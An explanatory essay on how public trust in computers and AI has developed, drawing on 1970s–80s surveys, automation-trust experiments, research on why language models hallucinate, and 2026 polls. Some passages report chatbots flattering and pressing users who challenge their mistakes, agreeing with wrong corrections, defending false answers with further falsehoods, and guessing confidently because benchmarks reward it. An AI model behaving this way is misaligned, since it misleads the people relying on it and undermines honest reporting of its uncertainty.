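People were more willing to call computers accurate when the wording of the question attributed mistakes to humans. In Creative Computing's *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* (1976), 67% of 300 adults and 72% of 543 young people agreed that programmers and operators make mistakes but that computers are, for the most part, error free. Only about one in ten thought that computers made mistakes at least 10% of the time. The magazine treated it as a fact that computers were error free and counted people who disagreed as wrong.

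This is HAL's defence again, and in 1976 it was a fair description of the hardware. But the magazine was counting only what Turing called errors of functioning. A bill is equally wrong whether the fault is in the circuits or the program. The Canadians who disputed the accuracy of computers may have been thinking of the bill, while the Americans who defended it may have been thinking of the circuits, so the two groups may have disagreed less than the figures suggest.

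By the early 1980s, one group of students trusted computers with some jobs much more than with others. Wagman (1983), in *A factor analytic study of the psychological implications of the computer*, asked 121 students at the University of Illinois to respond to 100 statements about computers in ten areas of life. Scores for each area ran from 10 (complete approval) to 70 (complete disapproval), with 40 as neutral. The students approved of computers in criminal justice (32.7) and in mathematics and statistics (34.3). They disapproved of computers in medicine (45.7), education (47.1) and, most of all, counselling (51.8).

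Wagman also found that statements about accuracy formed their own group, which included trust in computers to count votes and keep financial records. The students seem to have expected a machine rather like the ship's computer in *Star Trek*, which gets its facts right but which no one would think of as a counsellor. Probably few of them imagined a machine that was good at conversation but unreliable on facts.

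The Australian survey, published in 1983, found a lot of worry about jobs, dehumanisation and the control that computers could have over people's lives. The article suggested that attitudes might have changed over the previous decade, but Canadians had expressed similar worries in 1971. About 70% of them expected computers to cause unemployment, 62% felt that individuals were just becoming numbers and 28% thought computers would take over their personal lives. The change may have been small, or only a difference between countries.

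### The perfect automation schema

Besides surveys of what people say about machines in general, there are experiments that can show what people do when a particular machine fails. Much of this research concerns the *perfect automation schema*, a preconception that automated systems work almost perfectly, which makes trust fall sharply after an error. Gibson, Capiola and colleagues describe two parts of the schema: people start with high expectations of an automated system, and they are slow to forgive it once it fails. Other researchers call the second part all-or-none thinking, because people see a system as either working or broken.

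The idea began as an explanation for a puzzling result. *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids in a Visual Detection Task* (Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues, 2002) reported three experiments with nearly 275 students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. The students tended to rely on themselves, whatever help they had. They rated automated aids above human ones, but during the task they were more likely to neglect an automated aid than a human one.

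Dzindolet and colleagues could explain this if the students had started out expecting the aid to be nearly perfect. People who expect that of an aid rate it highly in advance and are disappointed after a few mistakes, whereas they are not shocked when a person makes mistakes. The assumption fitted the results, but the researchers did not measure the students' expectations directly.

Huber, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema*, tried to measure high expectations of automation separately from all-or-none thinking about it. In two studies, people filled in a questionnaire covering both, worked with automated aids that made mistakes, and reported how much they trusted the aids. High expectations and all-or-none thinking were only weakly related. All-or-none thinkers lost more trust after an error, but people with high expectations didn't.

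This sounds strange, because disappointment ought to be greatest for those who expected most. An example with invented numbers shows how it can happen. Suppose Anna believes that any automated aid is either sound, and never wrong, or broken, and wrong half the time. She is 95% sure that hers is sound, so she expects it to be right 97.5% of the time:

0.95 × 100% + 0.05 × 50% = 97.5%

Then the aid makes a mistake. Anna believes that a working aid never does, so she decides that hers is broken and now expects it to be right only half the time. Ben also starts by expecting the aid to be right 97.5% of the time, but he thinks that every aid makes a mistake about once in forty answers, so seeing one barely changes his mind. Since Anna and Ben started with the same high expectations, Anna lost her trust because of her all-or-none thinking.

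Anna's all-or-none reasoning is often correct for a rule-based program, such as the adding program that lacks the carrying step. Bowman and Poole reason the same way about HAL. This reasoning works less well for a language model, which can get one date wrong and the next hundred right.

The idea is sounder than the questionnaires used to measure it. Gibson and colleagues point out that the 2015 questionnaire had poor internal consistency, which means that people's answers to questions meant to measure the same thing didn't agree well. They wrote a more consistent version, but it predicted things such as whether people intended to rely on a system only about as well as the old one did.

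### Algorithm aversion

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments on nearly 2,400 people. It introduces them with the example of a driver who leaves the usual route and gets to work 20 minutes late. The driver will probably shrug it off, but may be reluctant to use a satnav again if it chose the detour. The paper uses the term "algorithm aversion" for people's tendency to choose a human forecaster over an algorithm that forecasts better.

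In the first experiment, 361 people played the part of a university admissions officer. They read real applications to a business school and predicted how well each student had done there, compared with the rest of the class. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same information. The experiment went like this:

1. The researchers divided people at random into four groups. For 15 applicants, one group made its own predictions, one watched the model's, one did both and one skipped this stage. Everyone who took part in it saw the right answer each time.
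2. Everyone chose whether their own predictions or the model's would decide their pay for ten more applicants, at a dollar for each prediction that came within five percentage places of the truth.
3. They made the ten predictions and then rated their confidence in the model and in themselves.

The model's predictions would have earned people $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own. But people who had watched the model were less likely to choose it, including those who had seen it outperform them. On a scale from 1 to 5, confidence in the model was 3.04 among people who had skipped the first stage and 2.49 among people who had watched the model. Seeing their own mistakes had much less effect on people's confidence in themselves, which was 2.70 in the group that skipped the first stage and 2.47 in the group that saw only its own predictions, a difference that could easily be due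 to chance.

Dietvorst and colleagues got a similar result when people chose between the model and another participant, so people's vanity about their own judgement can't be the whole explanation. They also got it when the task was to rank the American states by number of departing airline passengers, where people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's.

The largest of the airline experiments, with 1,036 people, also measured participants' expectations. On average, people who had not yet seen any forecasts expected the model to rank 30.4 of the 50 states exactly right and expected to get 16.7 right themselves. The true figures were 6.0 and 2.2. People who had watched the model still expected it to get about 15 right.

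These expectations were far too optimistic, but people didn't expect a flawless machine. The average newcomer thought the model would miss the exact rank of about twenty states. People overestimated themselves even more, predicting nearly eight times the true figure for their own performance, compared with five times for the model. Much of the optimism may have come from not knowing how hard the task was.

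The same experiment tested whether people abandon algorithms because they will accept only perfect forecasts. Every group thought the model had a better chance of a perfect forecast than a human did, the opposite of what we would expect if that were the reason. Even among people who thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right, 63% of those who hadn't seen it perform chose it, compared with 55% of those who had. Seeing the model perform had a real but modest effect, and most of these people still chose it.

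Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people learn more from a machine's mistake than from a human's. Their participants thought the model was better at avoiding obvious mistakes and weighing information consistently, but people were better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Someone who believes a machine can't improve has good reason to take its errors more seriously, much as Anna does. In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), the same researchers found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

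The people who lost confidence in the model had all seen the right answers. Dietvorst and colleagues expect people to be much more willing to use an algorithm when they don't see its errors. Someone who asks a chatbot for the date of an event seldom sees the right answer alongside the reply. Expecting too much may therefore have opposite effects before and after a person finds an error. They could believe a false date at first, then give up on the chatbot when a friend points out the mistake.

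### Experts, novices and AI

Later experiments cast doubt on the perfect automation schema. In *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, Rieger, Kugler and colleagues (2023) gave people a simulated medical X-ray task with an adviser. They told some participants that the adviser was an AI, others that it was a human expert and the rest that it was a human novice. The advice was perfect at first, then included errors, then was perfect again.

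Participants trusted the human expert most, the AI next and the novice least. Trust in all three advisers grew, fell after the errors and recovered in much the same way. This contradicts the perfect automation schema, under which participants would have trusted the AI most at the start and forgiven it least after the errors. In *Imperfect Automation Schema*, Rieger, Manzey and colleagues give that name to the new pattern, in which people trust an AI less than a human expert throughout but are no harsher on it after a failure.

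The ranking may help to explain why earlier studies disagreed. A machine that seems impressive beside a novice can seem second-rate beside an experienced doctor, so a study that compares machines with "people" needs to specify which people. The ranking doesn't explain everything, though. Rieger and colleagues found that people forgave humans and machines equally, which Dietvorst and colleagues did not, but the two studies used different tasks and measures. Dietvorst's participants had to bet money on one forecaster, while Rieger's rated and used a single adviser. "AI" in 2023 may also have brought different things to mind than "statistical model" did in 2015.

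Researchers in 2025 were still citing algorithm aversion, but with more qualifications. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) summarizes earlier findings that people avoid algorithms in some contexts and prefer them in others. Older people, women and experts in the subject tend to be more averse, and better-educated people less so. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) suggests that people want perfect predictions and have little tolerance for an algorithm's mistakes. Dietvorst's data support the claim about low tolerance better than the claim that people want perfection.

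It is also unclear how far this applies to chatbots. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* defines an algorithm as technology that makes decisions by a deterministic, step-by-step process, so the same input always gives the same result. The chatbot that gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai does not fit this definition well.

### Where the expectations came from

In *Trust and the Discrepancy Between Expectations and Actual Capabilities of Social Robots*, a chapter on robots designed to interact with people, Malle, Fischer and colleagues call the entertainment industry and public media "obvious sources" of inflated expectations, because they often exaggerate what robots can do. They mention research that compared the expectations people got from the media with their experience of a real robot. But they take the influence of entertainment as given and spend the chapter on other causes that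 do not depend on films.

Mitchell describes how people expect skills to go together in machines as they do in humans. If a robot says "Hi, how are you?", people assume that it can understand the answer, because a human who asked would. But the robot may not be able to process speech at all. Similarly, a robot that tutors a child well may fail to notice that the child is choking on a toy. Someone who had never seen a film could misjudge both robots.

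Sellers and designers can lead people to expect too much of robots. Malle and colleagues argue that a robot with a face or an emotional voice misleads people if it lacks the abilities those features suggest, and that it is deceptive to sell a robot by making it look more capable than it is. They also doubt that honest instructions would keep people from being misled, because people don't read manuals and they react automatically to eyes and speech.

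Rieger and colleagues changed people's trust in an adviser by changing what they called it. Dietvorst and colleagues told the people in their admissions experiments that the model was sophisticated and "put together by thoughtful analysts", which probably raised their expectations. If a sentence from an experimenter can raise expectations, years of advertising presumably can too, though neither study tested advertisements.

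Pocket calculators arrived too late to explain all the evidence that people believed machines don't make mistakes. They were only just coming on sale in 1971, so they can't have had much effect on the Canadians surveyed that June. Wagman's students, who trusted computers with statistics in the early 1980s, had probably used calculators at school. Mechanical adding machines were much older, but most people who came across one did so at work.

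Direct experience of computers can't have counted for much in 1971 either, since only 13% of the Canadians reported any direct contact with one. About half could tell that a computer had produced some of their bills. People could learn from a bill that computers do sums, and the most popular description of a computer was "very efficient mathematical machine". Professionals and managers, who knew more about computers than most, were more likely than others to choose it (71%) and less likely to choose "intelligent machine" (10%). Their better education could explain that difference as easily as their experience.

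If fiction had been the main source of people's beliefs in 1971, more of them should have believed in machines that think. HAL, Colossus and the M-5 all reason, talk and have purposes of their own. These traits separate them most clearly from a machine that prints bills, and they are the ones the public was least willing to believe real computers had. Newspapers had been calling computers "brains" since 1946, but that doesn't seem to have persuaded many people either.

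Fiction may have had more influence on people's fears. The Social Survey Research Centre concluded that people responded to the computer mainly as a symbol of rapid change and knew little about how it worked. Most accepted in principle that it would benefit society but were anxious about what it would do to them and their families. Phone bills can't have given many people the idea that computers would take over their personal lives. Stories like Landru's could have, but so could disputes at work about automation. A survey comparing people who had seen *2001* with similar people who hadn't would have tested this better.

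## How present AI systems fail

Most Canadians in the 1971 survey saw computers as efficient mathematical machines, and very few believed that computers could think as people do. Chatbots nearly reverse that picture, because they hold a conversation easily but get some facts wrong. Both the fluency and the mistakes come from how developers train language models.

### Why a language model produces falsehoods

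In the first stage of training, a model learns which words are likely to come next in a text. Suppose it has to continue "Adam Kalai was born on". It can arrive at a false date in four steps:

1. The training text contains a great many sentences of this form, so the model has learned that a date comes next.
2. If the text had mentioned this birthday often, as it does Einstein's, the model would give the right date a high probability.
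3. The text probably mentions Kalai's birthday rarely or never, and no rule connects people's names with their birthdays, so the model spreads the probability over many dates.
4. The software that runs the model picks one of them, and the finished sentence is as fluent as a true one.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate," a 2025 paper from OpenAI, proves that language models would make some false statements even if every sentence in their training text were true. The proof compares writing true statements with the easier task of sorting true statements from false ones, in a mixture with equal numbers of each. If a model's probabilities match the text it learned from, its error rate when writing will be at least about twice its error rate when sorting. For example, a model with no information about a person's birthday can only guess which dates are true, so it sorts half of them wrong. When it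 has to write a date itself, it is wrong 364 times out of 365, almost twice as often.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (2025) estimates how many factual errors to expect from a language model. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The estimate builds on Alan Turing's method for judging how much remains unseen. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species recorded only once, there is roughly a 20% chance that the next bird will belong to a new species. Similarly, many facts that appear once suggest many others that don't appear at all.

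Some errors come from how a model processes text rather than from missing facts. In one test, the model DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten tries it answered 2 or 3. Language models process text in chunks, here probably D, EEP, SEE and K, so they don't work with the separate letters. A related model that writes out its reasoning spelled the word letter by letter and got the right answer, 1.

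A model can also make a mistake worse by trying to justify it. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, collected wrong answers that ChatGPT and GPT-4 then justified with further false claims. When the researchers asked about the mistakes separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own and GPT-4 identified 87%. The models probably defended their wrong answers because that was the most natural way to continue the text. Both models are old now, and newer ones often reason before they answer, which should help.

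A machine that never hallucinates would be easy to build. OpenAI's researchers describe one that uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Such a machine would be close to the ship's computer in *Star Trek* but would make a poor chatbot.

### Why guessing pays

Further training could teach a chatbot to admit when it is unsure. Researchers at OpenAI think the usual tests of language models discourage this. They looked at ten popular tests and found that nine mark answers simply as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know".

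Suppose a model has 30% confidence in an answer. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or a blank earns nothing, a guess earns 0.3 points on average:

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3

A blank earns nothing, so guessing pays, and it would pay even at 1% confidence. If a wrong answer cost three points, the same guess would lose 1.8 points on average:

0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8

With that penalty, a guess is worth making only if the model is more than 75% confident. In general, a test that wants answers only above a confidence of *t* should take off *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong one, which is 1 point for 50% and 9 points for 90%. (OpenAI's paper prints 2 points for 75%, but its own formula gives 3.)

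Guessing can change a ranking a lot when wrong answers carry no penalty. Suppose two chatbots both know the answers to 70 questions out of 100. The cautious one leaves the other 30 blank and scores 70. The other guesses all 30 and gets nine right, so it scores 79 and looks like the better product, although it has made 21 false statements. If each false statement lost it three points, its score would fall to 16.

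OpenAI proposes adding such penalties to the tests that developers already compete on, and stating them in the instructions. Some school exams have worked this way, including the American SAT in earlier years. The proposal makes sense, but the paper doesn't measure how much the change would reduce hallucination. In one version of the birthday test, the researchers told the model to reply only if it knew the date, and it still gave three wrong dates.

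Dan Klein, a Berkeley professor who co-founded an AI company, sees a broader cause of AI's errors. In Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*, he calls the systems "plausibility engines" and points out that developers optimise them for things like speed and user satisfaction, which aren't the same as truth.

### Error rates in 2026

AI error rates depend on the model and the questions. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4.2%, on a test of factual questions called AA-Omniscience, among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. The 45% condition is needed because a model that declined every question would never hallucinate. Gemini 4 Carbon may also have declined many questions, so its 4.2% rate doesn't mean that it knew the other answers.

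In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind gave 18 models 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. In one, the model has to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those with no steam rising from them. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, answering 97.8% of the questions correctly on a single try. Google's small, fast Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite came last with 68.7%.

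These questions were harder for AI than they look, because the researchers kept only those that at least one earlier model had got wrong. Four people also answered each original question with pen and paper, and the average person was right 90.8% of the time. That figure overstates human accuracy, because the researchers dropped any question that more than one of the four got wrong. Even so, the best model was apparently more accurate than a typical person on these questions.

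Models do much worse in some areas. *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) reported in September that major models failed to answer financial questions correctly in 57% of cases, though some of those answers may have been incomplete rather than false. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, asked models about fake content and false claims circulating online. Several gave misinformation, even after Full Fact had published the facts.

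The tests used different models and scored their answers differently, so comparing a 2% error rate with a 57% one tells us little about which subjects are hardest. The comparison does show that a person's opinion of AI could reasonably depend on what they ask it.

### Uneven competence in 2026

AI systems' abilities look uneven when judged by what people find easy or hard. In *Humanity's First Exam*, people were least accurate at logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the easiest tasks for people and among the hardest for models. Across 19 kinds of question, models tended to do worse where people did better, with a correlation of −0.64. Kelly and colleagues wrote all the exam's questions to make models fail, so the pattern might be weaker for everyday questions.

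About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading a picture. Another 8% came from answering a more familiar question than the one asked. For example, a model might give the textbook answer to a well-known riddle after the researchers had changed its key condition. The mistake is understandable for a system trained to produce likely text, since the usual answer is by far the most common, but it makes the model look careless to anyone who has noticed the change.

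The research agents in OpenAI's November report show a similar spread, succeeding at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of coding tasks involving inference. A task counts towards the 25% only if nobody had to step in, so some of the other 75% were still useful.

Agents are also improving quickly. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks by themselves in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents, so better models may not explain all of the increase.

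AI could prove the Riemann hypothesis and miscount coffee mugs in the same month, partly because a mathematician with a proof checker needs only one correct proof, while a chatbot's user needs every answer to be right. OpenAI has warned that GPT-5 could hallucinate plausible-looking proofs, but a checker such as Lean would reject them with little effort.

Suppose a model finds a valid proof in only 1% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 500 succeeds is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99.3%. Now suppose a chatbot answers 99% of questions correctly. The chance that it answers 500 questions without a mistake is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. The chatbot is right far more often than the proof-finding model, but over 500 questions it will almost certainly disappoint someone who expects no mistakes.

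Kelly and colleagues measured the same difference on easy tasks. They wrote questions in groups of four similar versions and had every model answer each version six times. From the results, they calculated how each model would do in 16 tries at a group, four per version. The 12 best models would get at least one try right in nearly every group, but all 16 right in only 63.0% to 92.4% of groups. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest score.

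### How often a user meets a mistake

Even if a chatbot is right 98% of the time, a person who asks it ten questions a day has about a 76% chance of getting at least one wrong answer in a week. Assuming errors are independent, the chance that all 70 answers are right is 0.98^70, or about 24%.

Cutting the error rate to 0.2% would lower the weekly chance of at least one wrong answer to about 13%, but over a year of 3,650 questions the person would still get about seven wrong answers. Someone with a strong perfect automation schema might lose trust in the product after one.

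The 76% chance of at least one mistake in a week doesn't account for mistakes people miss. If they spot only one in five, the chance of noticing at least one in a week falls to about 24%. Someone could therefore think a chatbot is more reliable than it is, at least until somebody else points out an error.

The calculation also assumes that mistakes are spread evenly over questions, but they cluster. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors on the easy exam had fallen at random, it would have got all 16 tries right in about 70% of groups. It actually did so in 92.4%, because it tended to fail the same few questions repeatedly. A user who never asks that kind of question may go for months without seeing a mistake, while another user of the same product sees several in a day. Their accounts of it would differ greatly, though both could be accurate.

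A perfect record like the one HAL claims would be hard to keep even with a very low error rate. A ship's computer that made 1,000 decisions a day and got only one in a million wrong would still have about a 31% chance of making at least one mistake in a year, and HAL claims a clean record for every computer in its series. Tremper (2026) wrote in July, in *AI is not ready to fly solo in space*, that real AI wasn't yet intelligent enough to do the job of a fictional ship's AI, keeping a crew safe among unknowns. A computer in that job would also need a much lower error rate than today's chatbots have.

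### The fictional machine and the present one

Fictional machines are usually best at arithmetic and worst at humour and storytelling. Language models had the opposite strengths at first because they learned from human writing, and arithmetic was a weak point for years. GPT-6.2 Astra has largely overcome that weakness. On an exam's mathematical and rule-following questions, it would get every try right in 98.3% of groups of 16 tries.

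Smaller models still make mistakes that an adding machine never would. In 42 of 132 failures on simple text procedures, most of them by the smallest models, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then wrote a different final answer. Humour is harder to measure. Kelly and colleagues tested whether models could recognise obvious sarcasm, but not whether they could write a good joke.

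The strongest models are now quite consistent when someone repeats an easy question. In four tries at each question, GPT-6.2 Astra would be right every time on 97.5% of questions and at least once on 97.9%, so it would give a mix of right and wrong answers on only about 0.4%. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite would give mixed answers on about 31%. Small changes to a question can affect the results more than repeating it does. In one group of four similar questions about positions in space, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, but the models had little trouble with the other three.

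Axios describes a Harvard study in which Boston Consulting Group staff tried to expose a language model's mistakes. The more they objected, the more it tried to persuade them, for instance with flattery. Axios adds that chatbots often respond to correction by agreeing that they were wrong and then making another error.

Roscoe (2025), in *Contrasting AI and Human Hallucinations*, writes that if a user tells a chatbot that its correct answer to a maths problem is wrong, the chatbot is quite likely to agree and give a wrong one. Training models on replies that people like probably encourages this.

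Most wrong answers come without a warning. Kelly and colleagues used another AI model to label the failures on their exam, and it detected doubts or alternative answers in 39% of those from Anthropic's models, 14% from Google's and 7% from OpenAI's. They didn't label the correct answers, so the models that hedge more when wrong may also hedge more when right.

| | Machine in the classic stories | AI product in late 2026 |
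|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Always right. Even Mike's absurd overpayment is a deliberate joke. | Nearly always right in the strongest models, with odd slips in small ones |
| Humour and writing | Often poor. Mike can't tell which jokes are funny. | Fluent on almost any subject, though the jokes vary and the facts may be false |
| Consistency | The same right answer every time, until the failure that drives the plot | Good on repeated easy questions in the strongest models, but small changes in a question can cause an error |
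| Admitting error | HAL blames people. Nomad accepts its errors and destroys itself. | May argue, or may agree at once, even when the user is wrong |

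## What the public thinks of AI products now

Someone can use a chatbot every day, catch it in a mistake most weeks and still worry that it will take their job. Polls keep finding people like this, and the headlines about them are hard to follow because "trust in AI" can refer to at least four different impressions:

- AI is unreliable: its answers are often wrong.
- AI is dangerous: it will harm people or society.
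- AI is useful: it helps the person using it.
- AI is unwelcome: people don't want it in some part of their lives, however well it works.

A worker who fears that a chatbot will replace her presumably thinks it does the job fairly well. A reader who hates AI illustrations may have no complaint about their accuracy.

### What the polls ask

The poll question journalists quote most often probably comes from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 US adults between 22 and 28 June whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Of those surveyed, 52% were more concerned, 9% more excited and 37% equally both. In 2021, 37% were more concerned (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026, *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*).

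Pew's question doesn't cover why people are concerned. Someone who has caught a chatbot in ten errors and someone who thinks it will soon outwit her would both choose "more concerned", so the 52% is weak evidence about whether people think AI is accurate.

Words like "sceptical" can also mislead. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes Americans as "deeply skeptical of AI", based on a Pew survey of 5,119 adults in February. In that survey, 40% expected AI to have a negative impact on society over the next 20 years and 16% a positive one. Some 71% thought it would make their personal information less secure, and 63% said it was advancing too quickly, while 2% said too slowly. An AP-NORC poll in October found almost the same share, 64%, who thought it was advancing too quickly, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing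 too fast* (2026). In everyday speech, a sceptic about a machine doubts that it works, but these answers suggest that the public leans towards thinking AI does work, since few people would worry about the speed of a technology they thought useless.

Other polls are about the people in charge of AI. Johnson (2026), in *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms*, an opinion piece for Time, says that most voters don't trust the leaders of AI companies to decide in society's best interests. People can distrust these leaders without doubting their products. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* reports that two in three Americans think the government has done too little about AI, with little difference between Democrats and Republicans. The figure comes from an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 adults in February and March 2026.

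In November and December 2025, Anthropic had the pollster YouGov ask 51,993 Americans online, including people who never use AI, how good AI is at particular jobs. According to OraCore's *Anthropic's survey turns AI anxiety into policy*, three-quarters thought that AI at least matched people at research, and 44% thought so for service and support. Nearly half still wanted no AI in their own work. People make mistakes too, so thinking that AI matches them doesn't mean thinking it is accurate, but the ratings are hard to reconcile with the idea that the public thinks AI is incompetent.

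| Impression | A question that bears on it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable | How does AI compare with humans at research? (OraCore, on the 2025 YouGov survey) | 75% said as good or better |
| Dangerous | Will AI's impact on society over 20 years be positive or negative? (Gottfried and colleagues) | 40% negative, 16% positive |
| Useful | Does using chatbots help or hurt how informed you are? (Gottfried and colleagues) | 28% helps, 5% hurts, with 51% not using them |
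| Unwelcome | How much AI do you want in your own work? (OraCore, on the 2025 YouGov survey) | Nearly half wanted none |

### Heavy use and low trust

Use of AI products has grown quickly, though estimates of how many people use them vary. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of US adults used chatbots in February 2026 and 24% used them daily. In 2024, 33% said they used chatbots, in answer to a slightly different question. In May, Rainie and Anderson's *Human Purpose in Peril* (2026) found that 65% had used a large language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. AP-NORC (2026) found that only 11% used chatbots daily in the summer, up from 6% in 2024.

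It would be odd for more people to use a language model in one week than have ever used a chatbot. Some of Rainie and Anderson's respondents may have counted search engines' AI summaries, which 60% of Pew's respondents said they read. AP-NORC's figure may be low because its survey was about where people get information, so a person who uses a chatbot to draft emails could leave that out.

Most chatbot users think they benefit from chatbots. In the Pew survey, 28% of all adults, or 57% of the 49% who use chatbots, said chatbots made them better informed. About 10% of users said chatbots made them less informed. For productivity, 61% of users reported help and 10% reported harm. These figures are probably slightly too favorable, because people who tried a chatbot, found it useless and gave up may have counted themselves as non-users.

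Wider use of AI hasn't made the public less concerned, possibly because people use it for their own purposes but worry about its effect on society. Asked about the next 20 years, 31% expected AI to have a negative impact on themselves and 40% expected one on society. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, says in an interview with Wiblin that people are willing to use AI for daily chores but have persistent worries about what it will do to human abilities and whether anyone can control it.

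People's views of AI also depend on the stakes. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) found that 60% of adults were uncomfortable with AI being used for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, while 30% were comfortable. People were most open to AI translating for patients and least open to AI deciding insurance claims, and they generally wanted a human to review its work. Yet a fifth of the adults in Pew's February survey already used chatbots to get medical advice. The two results are compatible because people can ignore a chatbot's advice or check it with a doctor, but patients have much less control over software that a hospital has chosen.

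Some of the discomfort is about the users themselves. Rainie and Anderson found that 51% of language model users felt at least some of the time that they were being lazy or taking shortcuts, 39% said they were growing too dependent on the models for answers, and 22% had felt manipulated. Better accuracy wouldn't fix the first two problems, because a chatbot that never made a mistake would give people even less reason to think for themselves.

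Low trust in AI also needs to be compared with trust in other sources of information. Radcliffe and Burton (2026), in *Maybe America's trust problem isn't as dire as it looks*, point out that no source in the same AP-NORC poll had the strong trust of more than 27% of adults. Public television and radio reached that figure, and local and national television news each got 22%. A poll that asks only about AI can make distrust seem specific to AI when much of it is general.

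### Age, country and frequency of use

Young people are more familiar with AI than older people, but they don't like it more. In the February survey 57% of adults under 50 used ChatGPT, about twice the share of older people. But 48% of those under 30 expected AI to harm society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over. Young adults have also become more pessimistic since 2022 about what AI will do for patients' health. Perhaps young people are more worried because the next 20 years cover much of their careers, while retired people have less to lose from a change in the job market.

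Faverio and Kikuchi report that Americans are more worried about AI than people in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed in 2025. In the United States, 50% were more concerned than excited, compared with 16% in South Korea.

The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. About two-thirds said they used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it. People in emerging economies used it more than people in advanced ones and were more willing to trust it (57% against 39%). Use and trust therefore rise together across countries, but among Americans, the age group that uses AI most is the gloomiest about it. Comparisons between countries are shaky, however, because online surveys in poorer countries tend to reach younger and better educated people. The Melbourne researchers also found that people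 doubted AI's safety more than its technical ability, which is another reason not to treat "trust" as one thing.

How often people use AI seems to affect which faults they mention. The YouGov survey included non-users, and its most common worry was losing jobs (64%), followed by people becoming mentally dependent on AI (56%). The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs* led with these two fears. When Anthropic interviewed 80,508 users of its own chatbot, Claude, the top concern was unreliability, according to gentic.news' *Anthropic Survey of 80,508 Users Reveals AI's Dual Perception*. This makes sense, since people have to use a chatbot to catch its mistakes. The comparison is only suggestive, because Anthropic's interviewees were volunteers from many countries and were interviewed by an AI, while YouGov's respondents picked from a list. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people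 want from AI* reports that people usually felt both hope and alarm rather than dividing into camps.

### Glue, invented books and "slop"

Most people who have never caught a chatbot making an error have heard of one. In May 2024 Google began showing AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above search results for everyone in the United States. Within days, a user who searched for how to stop cheese sliding off pizza got a summary that suggested adding about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue to the sauce. The advice came from a joke posted on Reddit eleven years earlier. Another summary recommended eating at least one small rock a day, based on an article in the satirical newspaper *The Onion*.

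In both cases, the AI had found a joke and reported it as advice. It hadn't made anything up, so neither answer was a hallucination in the usual sense. Mike, the computer in Heinlein's novel, can't tell which jokes are funny and might have made the same mistake.

Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, responded at the end of that month. She wrote that Google had made more than a dozen technical changes, including limits on the use of satire and of forum posts that could contain misleading advice, and better detection of nonsensical questions. She also said that some of the worst answers circulating were fakes, such as one approving of smoking during pregnancy. The public's picture of Google's errors was therefore partly exaggerated, although the answer about glue was real.

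The best-known invented books appeared a year later, on 18 May 2025, when the *Chicago Sun-Times* carried a summer supplement with a list of 15 recommended books. A language model had made up ten of them and attributed them to real authors. One was a new thriller supposedly by Andy Weir, who wrote *Project Hail Mary*, in which a programmer discovers that an AI has become conscious and has been secretly influencing world events for years. The AI in this plot is rather like the machines in "The Evitable Conflict".

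The list came from King Features, which supplies material to many papers, and not from the newspaper's own staff. *The Philadelphia Inquirer* had printed it too. The freelancer who wrote it admitted he had used AI and not checked the result, and King Features stopped working with him. The *Sun-Times* removed the supplement from its digital edition and didn't charge subscribers for that day's paper.

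Google could change how its search summaries worked, but the newspapers' mistake was not checking, and people still make it. Axios reports that in 2026 a technology journalist lost his job after publishing quotations that an AI had made up, in a story about an AI agent that had gone rogue. *The New York Times* also found invented or misattributed quotations in *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI reshapes reality. These errors are much harder to spot than glue in a pizza recipe, because an invented quotation from a real person looks like any other until somebody asks that person.

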